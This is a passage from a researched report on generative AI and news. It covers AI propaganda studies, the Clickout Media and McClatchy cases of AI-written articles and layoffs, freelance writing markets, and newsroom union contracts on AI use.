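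Automation contributes least to the scrutiny of officials. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) found that American local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed. They attribute this to weaker monitoring of officials. An LLM can summarize a council's minutes, but the minutes won't include what the council wants to hide. Nobody seems to have tested whether automated local coverage reduces borrowing costs.

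### Has anyone measured harm to public knowledge?

Experiments show that AI-written propaganda can change readers' minds. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 8,221 Americans using GPT-3, an early LLM. About 24 percent of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original propaganda articles and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's versions. The researchers gave participants the articles and asked for their views immediately afterwards, so they didn't measure how many people would come across such articles or how long the effect would last.

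An article's effect on public opinion depends heavily on how many people read it. If an article raises agreement by 19 points among its readers, but only one adult in a thousand reads it, agreement among all adults rises by about 0.02 points. An ordinary opinion poll, with a margin of error of about 3 points, couldn't detect that change.

In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier similarly argue that fears about AI misinformation are overblown, because false stories were already plentiful and demand limits their effect. Most people read little misinformation. Allen and colleagues, for example, estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet. This is a good argument against inferring harm from the number of sites, but the estimate predates LLMs. It also counts mainly sites known for false stories, so it would miss an invented columnist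 in a respectable magazine.

Evidence from a real propaganda site partly supports the more worried view. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects after the change, and participants in an experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The study didn't measure whether the site's real readers changed their views.

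Chatbots could spread such material to people who never visit the sites. In a 2025 test by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 5 percent of chatbot answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The researchers think the cause was mostly a lack of reliable sources on certain questions rather than successful manipulation of the chatbots.

If they are right, false AI-written news is most likely to mislead people about subjects that few other outlets cover. Anyone who searches for the Super Bowl story will find plenty of accurate reports, but a false article about a county board may be the only one. Automated coverage could therefore help small towns and minor companies the most, but its errors could also do them the most harm.

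Researchers could measure exposure by matching NewsGuard's list to volunteers' browsing records, then test what volunteers who visited the listed sites know about the subjects they read about. This would still miss planted articles, which people read on ordinary news sites.

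## Are journalists losing work to AI?

Some journalists are losing work to AI. Several website owners have dismissed writers and published AI text instead, sometimes under invented names. But those owners mostly ran their sites to attract search traffic, and it is much harder to show that AI writing tools have cut jobs at ordinary newspapers. American newspapers had lost more than half of their newsroom jobs before ChatGPT existed, and AI may now eliminate more of their jobs by answering readers' questions than by writing articles. The clearest measured losses are among freelance writers on online job platforms, few of whom are journalists.

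### Sites that swapped writers for AI

Clickout Media, a marketing company that earns money when readers follow its links to online casinos, took over the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. By late February 2026 it was believed to have fired up to 20 staff, according to *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* (Waugh, 2026). Managers had told staff to reapply for jobs training AI "writers". One new Videogamer author, "Brian Merrygold", had a picture, a biography and articles that detectors rated as AI-generated. Videogamer's features editor, Cat Bussell, refused Clickout's offer of a job as an "AI editor", according to Aftermath's *The Secretive Company Filling Video Game Sites With Gambling And AI*.

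Clickout didn't answer questions in February, but by July it had told Press Gazette that it used "AI-assisted content where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits". That statement doesn't explain the dismissals or the invented authors.

Even at Clickout Media, AI wasn't the only cause of job losses. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, reports that Ben Touati, a freelancer, lost his work there in March. Managers told him they had let other freelancers go because AI had made everyone more productive, but they were dismissing him because Google had removed Esports Insider from its results and The Escapist barely made money. Switching to AI didn't fix the problem with Google, which later removed Videogamer too, according to OpenCritic's *Legacy Games Media Site VideoGamer Completely Removed From Google*.

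The writers had earned little. At GamesHub, another Clickout site, one writer was to earn $135 for an eight-hour shift of about six stories, or $22.50 a story. She told Aftermath this was better than her earlier jobs in games writing.

Brown Brothers Media, which owns the AI-filled sites described in the previous section, fired a "stunning proportion" of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI, according to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), which relies on former insiders. Months after the firings, co-founder Justin Brown warned in a video that AI would take many people's jobs, including writers'. The company admitted to varying degrees that it used AI to assist its writing, according to The A.V. Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*. Many of its writers were gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and nearby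 countries, whose jobs wouldn't appear in any count of newsroom layoffs.

Similarly, but on a smaller scale, G/O Media fired the Spanish-language writers of its technology site Gizmodo and tried to replace them with machine translations of the English articles, according to Futurism's *The Spanfeller Touch*.

### Newsroom cuts and the reasons given

The Pew Research Center estimated that American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. AI writing tools can't have caused that decline. More recently, Press Gazette counted at least 8,000 journalism job cuts in the UK, US and Canada in 2023 and nearly 4,000 in 2024, so cuts fell as the tools improved.

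No comparable total is available for 2026, but several large American publishers have announced cuts recently.

| Publisher | Cut | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, May 2025 | 21% of staff | Vulnerability to lost traffic, along with a push into AI |
| BuzzFeed, July 2026 | About 180 jobs, a third of staff | Debt and losses |
| AP, spring and summer 2026 | 20 journalists laid off, 19 video jobs moved to India, 10 photo editors due to go | A shift from print to visual journalism, and a larger production staff in India |
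| USA Today Co., September 2026 | Not disclosed | Changes in audiences, advertising and technology |
| McClatchy, September 2026 | More than 90 unionized workers | Too little subscriber interest |

Some of these job losses look more like AI replacing journalists than they are. Blackann's *Business Insider goes 'all in on AI'* puts the AI push and the layoffs in one headline, but chief executive Barbara Peng told staff that the company had to be able to survive extreme drops in traffic. BuzzFeed had also bet on AI, but The Next Web's *BuzzFeed bet on AI to save it* describes its layoffs as ordinary cost-cutting by a new owner. American journalists lost the jobs that AP moved to India, but those jobs still exist and were not replaced by AI.

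McClatchy, which owns 30 newspapers including the Miami Herald, is the hardest case to judge. Earlier in 2026 it introduced a "content scaling agent", an AI tool that summarizes reporters' articles and rewrites them for different audiences, and in September it laid off staff. *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (NewsGuild-CWA, 2026) reports that about 40 percent of the union's members there lost their jobs, while *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026) gives about 30 percent. With 90 layoffs, those shares imply a membership of about 225 or 300, respectively. Neither figure includes editors or the company's non-union papers.

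The jobs McClatchy cut are evidence that the tool did not directly replace people. The Charlotte Observer lost its only two investigative reporters, and the Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter and a photographer. The tool can't do any of those jobs. It also needs reporters' articles to rework, so it has less material when there are fewer reporters.

AI could still have influenced McClatchy's decision to cut local journalists. If reworked articles bring in readers cheaply, managers may see original reporting as expensive by comparison and spend less on it. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, cites an analysis in which AI-generated content made up as much as 20 percent of articles on the Miami Herald and Kansas City Star sites. McClatchy gave a different explanation in an internal memo, saying that five years of investment in local reporters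 hadn't attracted enough interest from subscribers.

McClatchy also told the union in Idaho that the layoffs weren't due to an inability to pay wages. This is weak evidence that it could have kept the reporters. Under US labor law, an employer that claims in bargaining that it can't pay can be made to show the union its accounts, so companies have good reason to avoid making that claim.

### Lost readers or automated writing?

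AI can eliminate journalists' jobs by writing articles, or by answering questions so that readers never visit the newspaper's site. This loss of readers can cut jobs even in a newsroom that bans AI. When Axios laid off staff in 2024, its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, blamed scattered reader attention and AI's ability to summarize news, according to Nieman Lab (2024).

Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Suppose a news site gets 40 percent of its visits from search, and half of those come from searches that now show a summary. If summaries reduce clicks by as much as the difference in Pew's data, the site loses about 9 percent of all its visits (0.40 × 0.50 × 7/15). The real effect could be smaller, because Google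 tends to show summaries for questions with short answers, and people might have clicked less after those searches anyway.

Each possible cause of layoffs should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Where cuts should be deepest | Articles published after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Falling advertising | Newsrooms that depend most on ads | Fewer |
| Lost search traffic | Newsrooms that got most readers from Google | Fewer |
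| AI writing tools | Newsrooms that adopted the tools early, mainly in rewriting and routine news | As many or more |

To tell the causes apart, researchers would need monthly records from a few hundred newsrooms, covering staff by role, revenue, traffic by source and AI use. Google introduced its AI summaries at different times in different countries, so researchers could compare similar newspapers in countries with and without them. The effect of AI writing tools is harder to study because struggling publishers may be the most eager to adopt them. Those publishers would then lose staff faster than others even if the tools replaced nobody.

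The closest available evidence is *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), by Zhao and Berman. It found a moderate drop in traffic to news publishers after August 2024, but no evidence that LLMs were replacing editorial jobs. Editorial and content jobs made up a growing share of publishers' new job advertisements, and large publishers weren't producing more text. These findings are more consistent with publishers losing readers than with publishers automating their writing.

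But the editorial share of job advertisements can rise while the number of editorial jobs falls. If a publisher goes from 30 editorial job advertisements out of 100 to 20 out of 50, the editorial share rises from 30 to 40 percent. The study's evidence is also mostly about large publishers, while the newspaper audit found heavy AI use mainly at a minority of small papers. The Danish study of chatbot use described earlier included journalists among its 11 occupations and found no clear effect on their pay or hours, but its data end in 2024.

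### Freelance writers

Freelance work should show an effect sooner, because a client can stop ordering articles without dismissing anyone. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied the freelance platform Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the writing-related work most exposed to it got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than freelancers in less exposed work. Freelancers with a record of good work were affected too.

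In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a much larger drop when they looked at job posts. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, clients were posting about 30 percent fewer writing jobs, compared with the trend for work that AI can't easily do. Job posts can fall more than freelancers' total earnings, because a freelancer who loses one client may find another or take a different kind of work.

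These platforms mostly sell product descriptions, web copy and similar text, so neither figure can be applied to reporters. The figures are probably more relevant to the writers at sites like Clickout's, whose work was closer to this kind of text than to investigative journalism. Both studies also cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when it wrote much worse than current models do.

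### What union contracts require

Unions can't do much about falling advertising, but they can bargain over how a newsroom uses AI.

| Newsroom | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| Politico | 60 days' notice of AI that would substantially affect job duties or lead to layoffs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering |
| Sacramento Bee (February 2026) | The introduction of AI can't directly lead to layoffs |
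| Four Washington papers and the Idaho Statesman (July 2026) | The company can't use AI to replace staff or impersonate journalists, or discipline them for a chatbot's mistakes |
| Centre Daily Times (August 2026) | Journalists can keep their names off AI-assisted stories without penalty |

In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its union contract when it published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and offered paying subscribers an AI tool that generated policy reports. The arbitrator found that Politico had not given the union proper notice and that the tools lacked the required human oversight. The ruling binds only Politico and its union, and it depended on the wording of their contract. It is still a useful precedent for other unions because it shows that an arbitrator will enforce contract requirements for notice and human oversight.

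The dispute at McClatchy also began over notice. The Sacramento Bee's newsroom learned about the content scaling agent only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story, according to Mills Rodrigo. Many of the union's contracts require the company to give notice, usually 30 days, before it introduces new technology. Unions at the Bee, the Miami Herald, the Kansas City Star and McClatchy's Idaho and Washington papers filed grievances, which are formal complaints that the company has broken a contract.

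The argument soon turned to bylines, and more than 30 of the Bee's 40 journalists refused to have theirs on stories made with the tool, according to CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026). One of them, Ariane Lange, interviews the families of people killed in traffic. She said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) that she now has to warn the families that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot.

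McClatchy's position was to use reporters' names unless a contract prevented it, so readers of different papers got different information about the same tool. According to Columbia Journalism Review and Gizmodo's *Newspaper Company Allegedly Puts Humans' Bylines on AI Articles*, stories at the Bee named only the editor. The Miami Herald described its AI stories as made from a named reporter's original work. The Centre Daily Times, a Pennsylvania paper then without a union, credited the reporting to the journalist and said the story was "produced with AI assistance". The NewsGuild-CWA's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI* reports that the paper's staff began discussing a union in late April and had a contract by August.

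None of these contracts prevented the September layoffs. At the Idaho Statesman, McClatchy dismissed ten reporters and three of the four editors less than three months after the new contract banned it from replacing staff with AI. Bryan Clark, a columnist who lost his job, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* that the union would go to arbitration if the company used AI to make up for the missing journalists. To win, the union would have to show that AI was doing the dismissed journalists' work. The clause may not apply if the company has simply stopped doing that work, for example by no longer covering city hall. Lange sees a similar weakness in the Bee's contract, where the word "directly" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

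Other publishers don't want such promises in a contract. The New York Times already requires human guidance and review when its newsroom uses generative AI. But in April 2026 its managers rejected or changed most of the union's AI proposals, including one that would have made human oversight a contractual duty. They argued that they need flexibility as the technology changes. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, made a similar argument after its staff went on strike for a day. Wanting flexibility is reasonable in a contract that lasts several years, but a rule that managers can change at any time gives journalists little protection.

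Reporters without such a clause have fewer options. At Cleveland.com, where the rewrite desk's AI drafts carry reporters' names, one reporter's byline appeared on a story she hadn't written. Clickout published AI articles under Touati's name two months after he lost his job, though he had no part in them. He filed a claim under European data protection law, and the company changed the byline to another writer's. In July, 28 casino articles appeared under Touati's name.

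### Do reporters get more time to report?

Publishers say automation takes over dull work and lets reporters do more of what only people can do. AP estimated that its automated earnings stories freed about a fifth of the time its staff had spent covering earnings. Chris Quinn, Cleveland.com's editor, wrote in February 2026 that taking writing away from some reporters had given them the equivalent of an extra workday each week, which they spent meeting people and finding stories. Both estimates are plausible because the newsrooms automated work that reporters had been doing. But the estimates come from the organizations themselves, and neither shows that readers got more original reporting.

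McClatchy's labor negotiator made a weaker claim to the Bee's union, saying that the tool lets journalists spend more time on original reporting "rather than manually creating alternate versions of content". The tool saves time only if reporters used to write those versions themselves. Otherwise it creates extra articles that somebody has to check. Lange says the tool's purpose is to increase the number of stories.

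Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) describes how the tool reworked a Bee article about sexual assault allegations against the congressman Eric Swalwell and mixed up different women's experiences in one sentence. The reporters who had worked on the original reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, and missed the mistake. McClatchy said only that an editor had found the sentence unclear. The review added work on a story the reporters had already finished.

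The Miami Herald hired an "AI-assisted reporter" in 2025 to oversee AI-produced articles. A colleague told Mills Rodrigo anonymously that by July 2026 that person was simply reporting on real estate.
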